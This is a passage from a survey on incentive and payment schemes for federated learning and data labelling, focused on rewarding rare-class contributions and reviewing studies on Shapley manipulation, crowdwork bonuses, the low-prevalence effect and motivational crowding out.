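The constant can depend on what the other clients report. For example, the server could pay a client an extra 500 euros whenever no other client reports having scans of the disease. If C is the only client that reports such scans, only C would receive the bonus. But C would also receive it if it reported none, so the bonus gives C no reason to contribute its scans. If no client has such scans, the server owes every client 500 euros.

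Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that their rule needs outside money, although a negative constant can recover some of it from the clients. The server must also be able to make clients supply the examples it requests.

Clients can also inflate the measured value of their data. A server might want to value a hospital's rare scans separately from its common ones, for example to pay more for the rare ones. To do this with Shapley values, the server has to ask the hospital to retrain on only part of its data, and it can't see which data the hospital actually uses. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that hospitals can exploit this by using better data in the tests where a good result raises their total score and worse data in the tests where a good result lowers it.

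In simulations with three clients, this raised a cheating client's Shapley value by 106% to 210%, depending on the type of federated learning. The other clients' combined value fell by the same absolute amount, because Shapley values add up to a fixed total. Leave-one-out scores rose by much larger percentages, partly because they started close to zero.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, Truth-Shapley, first scores each client using only groups of complete client datasets. It then divides each client's score among the parts of its data. Tests on parts of the data affect this division but not the client's total. Tests on the client's complete data can raise its total only if the model does well, so the client has no reason to use worse data. This assumes that clients believe their true, complete dataset is the best one they could use.

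Cheating was bound to have no effect on Truth-Shapley in the simulations, because the simulated clients cheated only where the scoring rule made it profitable, and under Truth-Shapley it never was. For each client as a whole, Truth-Shapley is the same as the ordinary Shapley value, so C would still get only 464 euros when the server measures overall accuracy. Truth-Shapley also can't detect wrong labels that a client uses consistently in every test.

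### Gaming the evaluation rules

Clients may try to raise the score that determines their pay instead of improving the model. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) argues that how much they can gain this way depends on what the server measures, which results it discloses, what it rewards and whom it audits. The paper defines a manipulability index, which is the most a client can raise its measured score per unit of harm to the model's real usefulness. If a client can raise its score by 6 points while making the model 2 points worse in practice, the index is at least 3. A second index, the price of gaming, measures how much usefulness the model loses when a given share of clients behave this way.

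Rare classes give clients a lot of opportunity to game their scores. A client that fits its update closely to a public test set lacking the rare class can raise its score while making the model worse at recognising that class.

Kim and colleagues recommend combining public tests with private ones. They also propose a method for dividing a limited audit budget among clients, which is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. Penalties have to be large enough to deter harmful gaming, but if they are too large they also discourage harmless cooperation between clients. Simulations and a test on clothing images matched these predictions.

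### Bargaining with a sole holder

A client that alone holds a class can refuse to take part unless the server pays more. *A VCG-based Fair Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* by Cong, Yu and colleagues (2020) doesn't deal with this case specifically, but its payment rule shows how much competition matters. It builds on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory, which pays client i

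$$p_i = c_i + S - S_{-i}$$

where S is the federation's surplus, meaning its revenue minus everyone's costs, and $S_{-i}$ is the best surplus it could achieve without client i.

Suppose the model earns 10,000 euros if it recognises the rare disease and 8,000 if it doesn't. A and B cost 1,000 euros each and C costs 300. The surplus is 7,700 euros with C and 6,000 without it, so C gets its cost of 300 euros plus the 1,700 it adds to the surplus, or 2,000 euros in total. Because only C holds data on the disease, it receives the full value of recognising it, and the buyer gains nothing from including C.

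Now suppose another hospital could supply equally good scans at a cost of 400 euros. Without C, the surplus would be 7,600 euros, so C's payment drops to 300 + 100 = 400 euros. The two hospitals could push the price back up to 2,000 euros by agreeing to join only as a pair.

The mechanism becomes unaffordable if several clients are indispensable. If losing any one of A, B and C made the model worthless, the server would owe each of them its costs plus 7,700 euros. These payments would total 25,400 euros, for a model that earns 10,000. Cong and colleagues therefore adjust the payments to keep them within the revenue, but they can guarantee this only if the server already has good estimates of costs and data quality. They also assume that clients can't exaggerate their data quality, which is doubtful when nobody else can check it.

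An auction doesn't solve the problem either, because an auction for a single class has no losing bid to set the price when only one client holds that class. The server could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer instead. Suppose C's data are worth 2,000 euros to the server, and C's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2,000 euros. If the server offers p, its expected gain is

$$(2{,}000 - p) \times \frac{p}{2{,}000}$$

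which is highest at p = 1,000. Half the time, C would refuse this offer even though there was a price at which both sides would gain.

C has less bargaining power if it also wants the finished model, or if the server can wait for another hospital to diagnose similar patients. The server could also pay to have the disease diagnosed elsewhere. This may be slow, but just having the option limits what C can demand.

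### What running networks pay for

Some networks already pay strangers to help train a model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scheme that pays participants in tokens on the Bittensor blockchain network. Anyone can join without approval. The researchers used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds.

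In each round, computers called validators test the updates of five randomly chosen participants. They measure how much each update Δ reduces the model's loss on a random sample D of the training data:

$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

where β is a small step size. These scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validators use only the ranking and keep a running rating, much as chess federations rate players.

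Gauntlet also has to catch participants who copy others' updates or register twice and send the same update. It assigns different data to each participant in every round and checks whether the update helps more on that data than on random data. Over time, this gives a positive score to participants who trained on their assigned data and a score near zero to those who didn't. Failing a basic check, such as a deadline, reduces the score by a quarter. The validators multiply this score by the rating to get the participant's final score $s_p$, and the participant's share of the tokens is

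$$\frac{(s_p - s_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (s_k - s_{\min})^2}$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score. If three participants are 1, 2 and 3 points above the lowest, they get 7%, 29% and 64% of the tokens. Without the squares, they would get 17%, 33% and 50%. Lidin and colleagues want someone with ten graphics processors to run one strong participant instead of ten weak ones.

The payments seem to have led participants to process extra data or tune their methods, since their model improved faster during the first half of training than one the researchers trained conventionally with a standard amount of data per round. The finished model was about as good as the conventional one on three standard tests.

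Gauntlet has no bonus for rarity. It assumes that everyone trains on random samples of the same data, taken from a public collection of web pages. Participants can add their own data, but text in a rare language would earn them a reward only for how much it lowered the loss on random samples, where that language hardly appears. Only the 15 highest-scoring participants influence the model in each round, so someone with unusual data might have no effect on it.

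*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports using Gauntlet for a model with 72 billion parameters. The validators again compare results on assigned and unassigned data, and the network rescales updates so that no participant can dominate the average by sending a very large one. The scoring the paper describes doesn't reward rarity either.

Another Bittensor network used to give the whole reward to the best model, which encouraged participants to keep good models to themselves. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) instead pays tokens in proportion to the work each participant does. Like Gauntlet, it pays mainly for computing. A hospital with the only scans of a disease could earn tokens in these networks by running its processors, but would get no extra pay for having the scans.

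## What pay does to the accuracy of labels

All these payment rules depend on people labeling more carefully when careful labels earn more. Most experiments on this used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the device-counting test also took place, and their results seem to conflict. In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments in which higher pay got people to do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than workers who earned less. Paying for each completed batch of tasks produced better work for less money than paying for each task.

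Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 financial and social incentive schemes in 2011 and found little difference between most of them. The exceptions tied pay to other workers' answers, for instance by penalising workers who disagreed with the rest. But Ho, Suri and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) that the study's bonuses for good work were only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment.

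### When a bonus improves the work

Ho and colleagues paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling errors. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found. These workers found 1.3 more errors on average than workers without a bonus (p = 0.042). A third group got the extra dollar regardless of how many errors they found, and also found 1.3 more. The conditional bonus cost about 36 cents for each additional error found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional one.

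Surprisingly, even the unconditional dollar helped. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers fear rejection, which costs them the payment and damages their rating on the site, so they take more care when they have more to lose. In support of this, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors when the instructions guaranteed payment for finding just one. Ho and colleagues think higher pay didn't improve quality in earlier studies because the tasks were easy or the instructions had already shown workers what was expected.

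They write the worker's expected benefit from producing quality q as

$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

where p is the base payment, b the bonus and c(q) the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs. Suppose the base is 50 cents, the bonus is a dollar and careful work costs 60 cents' worth of effort. A worker who gives careless work a 90% chance of acceptance and a 20% chance of the bonus expects 65 cents from it. If care raises those chances to 100% and 80%, careful work is worth 70 cents after the effort, and the worker takes care. With a bonus of 5 cents, careless work is worth 46 cents and careful work −6. And if the task is so hard that care raises the chance of the dollar only to 30%, careful work is worth 20 cents and the worker doesn't bother.

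The experiments fit this model quite well. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect on proofreading, while across all the bonus sizes an extra dollar went with 1.4 more errors found. Bonuses also worked only on some tasks:

| Task | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of a one-dollar bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, by 0.42 errors per minute | 1.3 more errors found |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Yes, by 0.17 answers per minute | More correct answers than under any other payment |
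| Transcribing handwriting | No | No significant effect |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | No significant effect |

Workers without a bonus got 95.2% of the handwriting right, which left little room for a bonus to improve accuracy. They got only 75.4% of the accented speech right, but apparently more effort would not have helped them understand the rest. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend a small trial at fixed pay before offering bonuses, to see whether people who spend longer on the task do it better.

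This is a sensible test for a server that wants to buy scan labels, though four tasks are limited evidence. People who work slowly may also be more conscientious or more skilled, in which case paying others to slow down would help less than the trial suggests. The proofreading result has another weakness, because neither the bonus nor the score penalised workers for flagging correctly spelled words. The picture test is more convincing because half of its pairs were identical, so workers couldn't improve their scores just by reporting more differences.

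Believing that someone is checking can make workers more honest, even when they don't know how the check works. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked 3,854 people to toss a coin five times and paid them one cent for every head they reported. Without any check, 57% of reported tosses were heads. The share was 53% among participants who read that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus. More than half of the excess over the expected 50% disappeared, even though participants never saw their scores. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the bonus, and it measured honesty, not the ability to label.

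### Paying for each mark

The easiest bonus to administer pays for every rare label, right or wrong. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) tested something close to this. In the study, 356 Mechanical Turk workers searched graphs of stars' brightness and marked the small dips that occur when a planet passes in front of a star. Three quarters of the graphs had no planet. One group earned 2 cents per mark, another 3.3 cents per graph, and the third 8 cents per minute. Average earnings were similar, at $4.80 to $5.58 an hour.

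| Payment | Marks per graph | Seconds per graph | Share of marks that were right | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per mark | 1.90 | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Per graph | 1.38 | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Per minute | 1.35 | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Workers who earned money for each mark made 41% more marks than those on a time rate, but found slightly fewer dips overall. They did better on the hardest graphs and worse on the easy ones. In an earlier pilot, workers earned more than twice as much per mark but made 1.96 marks per graph, hardly more than at the lower rate. So a server probably couldn't solve the problem of false marks by paying less per mark.

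None of these payments depended on accuracy, but Mao and colleagues allowed at most eight marks per graph, so workers couldn't cover the graph in marks. Many workers said they stopped because they were unsure of the quality of their work, partly for fear of rejection. Without that fear, payment per mark might have done worse.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as visible, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

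Professionals show the same effect. WBUR (2011) reported on a test in which radiologists missed 12% of cancers when they read 100 cases in one sitting, half of which had cancer. They missed 30% when they read the same kind of cases during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare. The difference between the two rates matters more than the 30% itself, which Wolfe warned doesn't measure the radiologists' ordinary performance because the test included many difficult cases.

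The effect may be much larger for even rarer targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some items may have been harder to see than others, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

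A labeller can miss more cases either because they have become worse at telling diseased scans from healthy ones or because they demand more evidence before reporting disease. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of diseased scans that a labeller reports as diseased and F the share of healthy ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\quad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the ability to see the difference. The criterion, c, is higher for labellers who are more reluctant to report disease. The labellers in the earlier example found 70% of rare cases and wrongly reported disease in 2.3% of other scans, so their sensitivity is about 2.5 and their criterion about 0.7.

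*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity changed by only 0.13, which was not significant. The direction of the result is hard to doubt, although small studies reported larger shifts, which suggests some publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

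Lapses of attention may contribute too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues compared searches for targets present in 10% and 50% of trials, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If they're right, paying labellers to stay attentive could help them catch some rare cases without making them more willing to report disease.

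### What a bonus for rare labels buys

A server can make labellers less reluctant by paying more for correct rare labels. If a correct common label pays 1, a correct rare label pays k and a wrong label pays nothing, a labeller earns the most by reporting the disease whenever its probability is above

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

Suppose 40 of 1,000 scans show the disease and the labeller's sensitivity is 2.5. If the labeller weighs the evidence perfectly, the results are:

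| Pay for a correct rare label | Reports disease when its probability is above | Rare cases found, out of 40 | False alarms | Share of rare labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 6 | 78% |
| 4 | 20% | 28 | 24 | 54% |
| 24 | 4% | 36 | 101 | 26% |

The labeller's sensitivity is 2.5 in all three rows. If extra effort raised it to 3, the labeller could find 34 cases with the same 24 false alarms as in the second row.

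The third row shows the result of dividing the bonus for checked labels by the frequency of the true class, as suggested earlier. When 4% of cases are rare, that rule pays 24 times as much for a rare label as for a common one, and nearly three quarters of the rare labels are wrong. Training on them would corrupt what the model learns about the rare class, so a smaller multiple would usually be better for training labels.

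People respond to such payments, though less reliably than the calculation assumes. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied how often a target appeared, the reward for finding it and the penalty for missing it. A higher reward restored detection of rare targets, and a model in which people maximise their expected reward predicted their behaviour accurately. This suggests that a bonus can work, but maximising reward also produces the false alarms in the table.

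The effect was weaker when people had to look for several things at once. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, asked participants to search for three targets, which made up 70%, 20% and 10% of the targets shown. In one experiment, every correct and fast answer earned 2 points towards a lottery. In another, the rarest target earned 7 points and the more common ones earned less. The larger reward made people faster and more accurate on the rarest target, but they still missed it more often than the most common one. The comparison was exploratory, with 36 participants recruited for each experiment. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also note that in other studies the effect of rarity outweighed that of reward. Radiologists also look for many things at once, so this is probably the more realistic test.

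Kunar and colleagues changed people's criterion with feedback instead of money. They showed 60 people with no medical training 500 mammograms each, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block of images, some participants were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers, while most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than those without feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity didn't change significantly. In a second experiment, which gave people false feedback about both kinds of error, misses didn't fall and false alarms still rose. If a server had measured only the number of cancers found in the first experiment, the labellers would have appeared to improve.

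The timing of payment may also matter. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirms that a healthy image is healthy, which reinforces the expectation that the next one will be too. Paying after every label would give people the same feedback. Paying at the end of a batch may avoid this, but the evidence on feedback after blocks of images comes from a single publication.

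Adding a second labeller is one way to get the benefit of a generous bonus without most of the false alarms. In the third row, the first labeller reports disease in 137 scans, of which 26% show it. Suppose a second labeller with the same sensitivity reads only those 137 scans and earns the same for every correct label. If the two make mistakes independently, about 28 true cases and 5 false alarms remain. That is as many true cases as in the second row, with about a fifth of the false alarms, and it requires 14% more readings. In practice, labellers tend to find the same scans difficult, so the gain would be smaller. If only one hospital has cases of a disease, the second labeller could be a colleague of the first.

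### Effort drawn away from rare cases

The previous section's bonus also has to compete with whatever else the labeller earns money for. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. Suppose a worker divides effort between two tasks, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and earns

$$w + \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2$$

where w is a fixed wage, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are noisy measurements of the effort on each task, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the rates of pay. If the worker cares only about the total effort, all of it goes to the task with the higher rate. When nobody can measure the second task, $\alpha_2$ has to be zero, and any bonus for the first task pulls effort away from the second. If the second task is essential, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus at all, provided the worker is willing to make some effort without one.

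Paying for overall accuracy can reward work on common classes more than work on a rare class, even when the rare class would improve more. Suppose a hospital has 950 common scans and 50 rare ones, and is paid one euro for each additional correct label. An hour of general checking would correct ten common labels, earning 10 euros and raising accuracy on the common class by about one percentage point. An hour spent looking for signs of the rare disease would correct five rare labels, earning only 5 euros but raising accuracy on the rare class by ten percentage points.

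Paying more than 2 euros per correct rare label would reverse the hospital's choice if the server could measure the accuracy of those labels well. But if an expert checks 100 scans at random, only about five will be rare, which is too few to show a ten-point improvement reliably. A large bonus based on those five would depend mostly on chance. For the common class, the standard error is only about 2 points at 95% accuracy. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis implies that the server should weaken the bonus for common scans too, or the hospital will neglect the rare ones.

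Labellers can neglect rare cases on purpose, even though they don't know which scans are rare until they've looked, because they can decide which signs to look for and when to stop looking. The baggage-game researchers think that players did this and gave very rare items a low priority. A hospital can make the same decision for all its scans at once, for example by dropping a test that reveals only one uncommon disease.

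### Labellers who use AI models

Paid labellers may hand the work to an AI model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers asked to summarise research abstracts used a language model to do it. The figure is only a rough guide to what labellers do now, because the task was writing rather than labelling and models have since become much better with both text and images.

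If the server only wants correct labels, it needn't care who or what produced them. The difficulty is that a free and fairly accurate model makes careful human work more expensive to reward. In the earlier example, where care cost a hospital 2 euros per case and raised its accuracy from 50% to 90%, the server had to pay an average of 4.50 euros per case. Suppose a careless hospital can now copy a model that is right 80% of the time. By the same formula, expected pay has to rise to

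$$\frac{2 \times 0.9}{0.9-0.8} = 18 \text{ euros per case}$$

If the model is as accurate as the careful hospital, no bonus for correct labels can make the hospital do the labeling itself, and the server would gain little if it did.

The server could run the same model and pay only for labels that correct its mistakes. But with two classes, a labeller who contradicted the model every time would correct all its mistakes without looking at the scans. To prevent this, the server would also have to deduct money when a labeller is wrong and the model is right.

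Payments for agreement are more vulnerable because labellers who copy the same AI model always agree, so they can earn more than honest ones even if the model picks the wrong scans. The old scanner's mark created the same loophole, but an AI model gives labellers a shared answer for almost any task, even if they don't know each other or intend to cheat.

Known answers still help, especially if they include cases that common models get wrong. Such cases are likely to be found among diseases that few hospitals have recorded, so human judgement may remain worth paying for in rare classes after it stops being worth paying for in common classes.

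### From crowd workers to hospitals

Ho and colleagues paid workers at most $1.50 for tasks that took a few minutes each. A hospital makes decisions differently from these workers, partly because the person who labels the scans may never receive the money. A salaried radiologist has no more reason to look carefully when the hospital earns a bonus, unless the hospital shares some of it with radiologists or uses it to give them more time.

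However, institutions can do things that individuals can't. Bonuses didn't make Mechanical Turk workers better at understanding heavy accents within a few minutes, but a firm could have hired someone with the same accent. A hospital can pay for training, a specialist or a second reader, so money might improve its labels even if its current staff were no more accurate when they worked more slowly in a trial.

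Mao and colleagues cite a study of performance pay at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. Productivity rose by 44% after the company switched from hourly wages to payment per windscreen. Safelite also had a policy that discouraged shoddy work. The result may not carry over to labelling, because a badly fitted windscreen is much easier to notice than a missed rare disease.

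The low-prevalence effect probably carries over to professionals. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far rarity shifted their criterion. It's less clear that professionals respond to bonuses in the same way, because the payoff experiments used small rewards in artificial searches, and a radiologist already has strong reasons not to miss a cancer.

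Hospitals also have less reason to fear rejection than Mechanical Turk workers, who depend on their ratings for future work, because a server can't easily turn away the only hospital that has data for a class. The bonus also has to be large enough to notice. In the chest X-ray simulation, better labels would have earned a hospital about 1.3 cents per scan. Ho and colleagues saw little or no effect from 5 cents on a task that took several minutes.

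## Rewards other than money, and when money backfires

A bonus of about a cent per scan could make hospital staff less motivated to label carefully. They may already do so because they care about patients or the research, and a payment can weaken those motives, an effect economists call crowding out. Results from experiments on crowding out conflict, partly because the experiments measured different things.

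### Paying too little

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, reported two of the best-known experiments. In the first, 160 students in Haifa received 60 shekels each for taking a 50-question test that depended mostly on effort. Some also earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer (0.1 shekels was worth about 3 US cents). In the second, 90 pairs of high-school pupils collected money for charity from door to door. Some pairs worked unpaid, and others were promised 1% or 10% of what they collected. An earlier version, *Pay Enough* (1998), gives these averages:

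| | No bonus | Lowest bonus | Middle bonus | Highest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 50 | 28.4 | 23.1 | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| Shekels collected per pair | 239 | 154 | – | 219 |

People did worse with the smallest payment than with no payment or a larger one. But the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because the drop from no bonus to the lowest one was not significant at the usual 5% level in either experiment (p = 0.09 and 0.10). Much of the drop came from people who hardly tried. Eight of the 40 students on the lowest bonus got nothing right, compared with four of those with no bonus. Nine of the 30 pairs paid 1% collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs. Each version of the charity experiment also involved only two groups of pupils, so a difference between the groups could be mistaken for an effect of pay.

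Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that once someone mentions money, people start to weigh the pay against the effort. In the simplest version, any payment removes other motivation worth K per answer, so a bonus of p increases effort only if p is larger than K. On the Haifa test, K would be between 0.1 and 1 shekel. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) discuss another explanation, that an offer of money makes people suspect that the task is hard or boring, or that they aren't good at it. If that is the reason, a server might avoid the harm by telling hospitals why it pays.

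People who set payments may not expect a payment to lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini let 53 other students earn 1 shekel for each answer a test-taker got right, and asked whether they wanted to give the test-taker 0.1 shekels of each shekel earned. Of the 53 students, 46 chose to pay, which on these averages would have reduced both their own earnings and the test-taker's score.

The 5-cent bonus in Ho and colleagues' study didn't clearly make proofreading worse. Mechanical Turk workers already work for money, so they have less unpaid motivation to lose. A hospital that joins a federation to support research is probably more like the pupils collecting for charity.

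### Paying for blood

The debate about crowding out goes back to *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which Richard Titmuss argued against paying blood donors. He predicted that paid blood would be of lower quality, because donors would hide illnesses that might cost them the payment, and that each usable unit would cost more. Many people think he predicted that payment would reduce the supply of blood, but *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) points out that he didn't.

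This prediction fits the problem with rare labels better than crowding out does. A client paid for rare cases has a reason to hide its doubts about them, whether or not the money changes how much it cares about patients.

Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), tested whether payment reduces the supply of blood donors. They asked 262 Swedish students to take the health examination required of new donors. Of those offered nothing, 43% agreed, compared with 33% of those offered 50 kronor (about 7 dollars) and 44% of those who could either take the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. None of these differences was statistically significant.

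Among women, however, the payment reduced the share who agreed from 52% to 30%, and the charity option brought it back to 53%. Both changes were significant. About a third of men agreed whatever the offer. One possible explanation is that people give blood partly to be seen as generous, which is harder when they are paid. But Mellström and Johannesson hadn't predicted a difference between the sexes or designed the experiment to look for one. According to Niza and colleagues, larger studies didn't find the same effect, so it may well be due to chance.

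Field studies by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found instead that rewards increased blood donations. *Will There Be Blood?* (2012) used data from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and a field experiment. Larger rewards increased donations more, and the share of donors who were ineligible to give blood didn't rise. In *Rewarding Volunteers*, people offered gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 were more likely to donate. Macis argues that the earlier case against payment rested on uncontrolled studies, surveys and hypothetical choices in laboratories.

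The gain was smaller than it looked, because many of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive that offered no reward, and some donations had only shifted in time. A bonus for rare scans could have the same effect if several federations want the same hospital's data. The paying federation's model would improve, but much of the improvement would come from contributions that the other federations would otherwise have received.

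Niza and colleagues pooled five randomised studies and found that the odds of donating blood were 1.22 times as high with an incentive as without one (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.63). That interval includes both no effect and a substantial increase, but they conclude that incentives don't work and therefore waste money. Only two studies measured the quality of the blood. Gift cards made no difference to it in one, and a free cholesterol test led to slightly more rejected donations in the other. Both studies involved people who had given blood before, while Titmuss worried mainly about new donors attracted by money.

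Modest rewards therefore probably increase blood donation a little in the short run, and the evidence that they reduce it is weak. The size of the reward can't explain why the studies disagree, since the Swedish payment was worth about as much as the American gift cards. A gift card may feel less like a wage than cash does. If crowding out is a concern, a server could copy the charity option by letting a hospital send its bonus to research on the disease.

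### Quality, and what happens when pay stops

Psychologists have mostly studied whether people lose interest in a task after being paid for it. Gneezy and Rustichini describe a 1971 experiment by Edward Deci in which students played with a puzzle in three sessions, and one group earned money for solving it in the second. In the third session, when nobody was paid, that group spent less time on the puzzle than the other students. This result should worry a server operator who pays for careful labels in the first year and then runs out of money, although *Rewarding Volunteers* found no long-term effect of rewards on blood donation.

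*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sports, covering 212,468 people. Intrinsic motivation, or doing something for its own sake, had a correlation with performance of between 0.21 and 0.45, so it accounted for roughly 4% to 20% of the variation in performance between people. It predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance when the incentive depended directly on performance.

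This fits the planet-hunting experiment, where workers paid per mark made more marks but found no more planets. It suggests that a server should pay per label when it needs many easy labels, and choose people who care about the disease when it needs a few hard ones. But a correlation doesn't show that interest causes good work; as Cerasoli and colleagues acknowledge, people may also come to enjoy what they do well. They also argue that intrinsic motivation and incentives needn't work against each other, so the results don't justify leaving careful experts unpaid.

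### Better models for better contributors

A federation can also reward its best contributors by giving them the best version of the model. Kong, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Incentivizing Federated Learning*, propose a simple way to do this. In each round, the server tests every client's model on a validation set and ranks them. It then combines each client's model only with those that ranked lower, so the top client benefits from everyone's data and the bottom client gets its own model back.

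Kong and colleagues prove that clients will contribute at least as much data as in ordinary federated learning and, under further conditions, all the data they have. The proof assumes that the quality of a client's data depends only on the amount. They report no experiments, and acknowledge that only the client with the most data gets a model about as good as the one everyone would normally share.

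The assumption about quality fails for a rare-class client. In the three-client example, A and B hold only the common class and C only the rare one. Suppose A ranks just above B:

| Server ranks by | A's model uses data from | B's model uses data from | C's model uses data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | A, B, C | B, C | C |
| Mean of the class accuracies | A, B | B | A, B, C |

If the server ranks by overall accuracy, C's model comes last, so C teaches the others to recognise the rare disease but gets back a model that labels every scan as rare. If the server ranks by the mean of the class accuracies, C's model comes first, and C is the only client whose model recognises both classes. The choice of value function therefore determines which hospitals get a model that can diagnose the disease.

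Wu, Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, use a gentler method. The server chooses how many of the other clients' updates to share with each client in a round, and picks them at random. The share is

$$\gamma_i = \min\left\{\left(\frac{p_i}{p_{\text{ceil}}}\right)^{1-\kappa},\; 1\right\}$$

where $p_i$ is the client's contribution, $p_{\text{ceil}}$ is the level that earns full access, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets how generous the server is. The client's new model combines these updates with its own. In a federation of 50 clients, one that contributes a quarter of the ceiling receives 13 of the other 49 updates if κ is 0, 25 if κ is 0.5 and all of them if κ is 1.

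Wu and colleagues prove that larger contributors get models with a better guarantee on their error. But they found that if even one client contributes less than the ceiling, no client's model is guaranteed to approach the best possible one. They add a recovery step, in which each client has a small probability q per round of receiving a good reference model. With this step, every client's model approaches the optimum in the long run, though small contributors wait longer for a good model. The proofs require strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

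In tests with 50 clients, the method matched or beat its rivals in 24 of 29 settings on the share of clients who received a model at least as accurate as one they trained alone. Its weakest result came when each client had only three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Only 46% of clients received such a model, though the four rival methods managed 2% or less. If the test covered all ten classes, as the method's purpose implies, a client training alone could have got at most 30% right, so more than half of the clients received a model that was less than 30% accurate.

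A free rider that contributed very little ended up with 4.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when κ was 0 and the server never sent the reference model. Wu and colleagues note that a free rider's model gets worse again after each recovery step, but the free rider could avoid this by saving the reference model when it receives it. At q = 0.01, one of the values they tested, it has a 63% chance of receiving the reference model at least once during the last 100 rounds, when training is nearly complete.

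This method has a different problem, because it hardly punishes C for contributing little. Scored by overall accuracy, C contributes about a tenth as much as A or B, so it would receive one of their updates in each round instead of both. But A and B have similar data, so even if C only ever received A's updates, its model would be worth about 0.895 instead of 0.933. C therefore has little to gain by improving its labels. If C is a specialist clinic that never sees the common class, it has even less reason to want A's and B's updates.

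Limited access makes other low contributors' models less reliable on the rare class. A client that receives 13 of 49 updates gets C's update in 27% of rounds. C's average influence on that client's model hardly changes, but it is concentrated in those rounds, and the model may forget the rare disease between them.

In medicine, this penalty falls on patients, who had no say in how much data their hospital contributed. The hospitals with the least to contribute may also need the most help with diagnosis. In ShapFed's test on skin images, the two smallest centres did worse with individually adjusted models than with ordinary averaging. A federation that gives 50 hospitals 50 different models also has to check that each model is safe. It seems better to give every hospital the best model for clinical use and to reward contributors with money, publications or earlier access for research.

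### Sharing predictions instead of models

*Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of reward. Each client labels a public set of examples with its own model, without sharing the model or its updates. A trusted host then combines the labels into a joint prediction for each example. A client's reward is a random selection of these joint predictions, which it can use as training labels.

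The host gives each client's model a weight on each example, and the client's contribution $\phi_i$ is its average weight. The top contributor gets all the predictions, and the others get a number in proportion to their contributions. A client can also buy more. If the full set of predictions has a value of 1, a client that pays $m_i$ receives additional predictions worth

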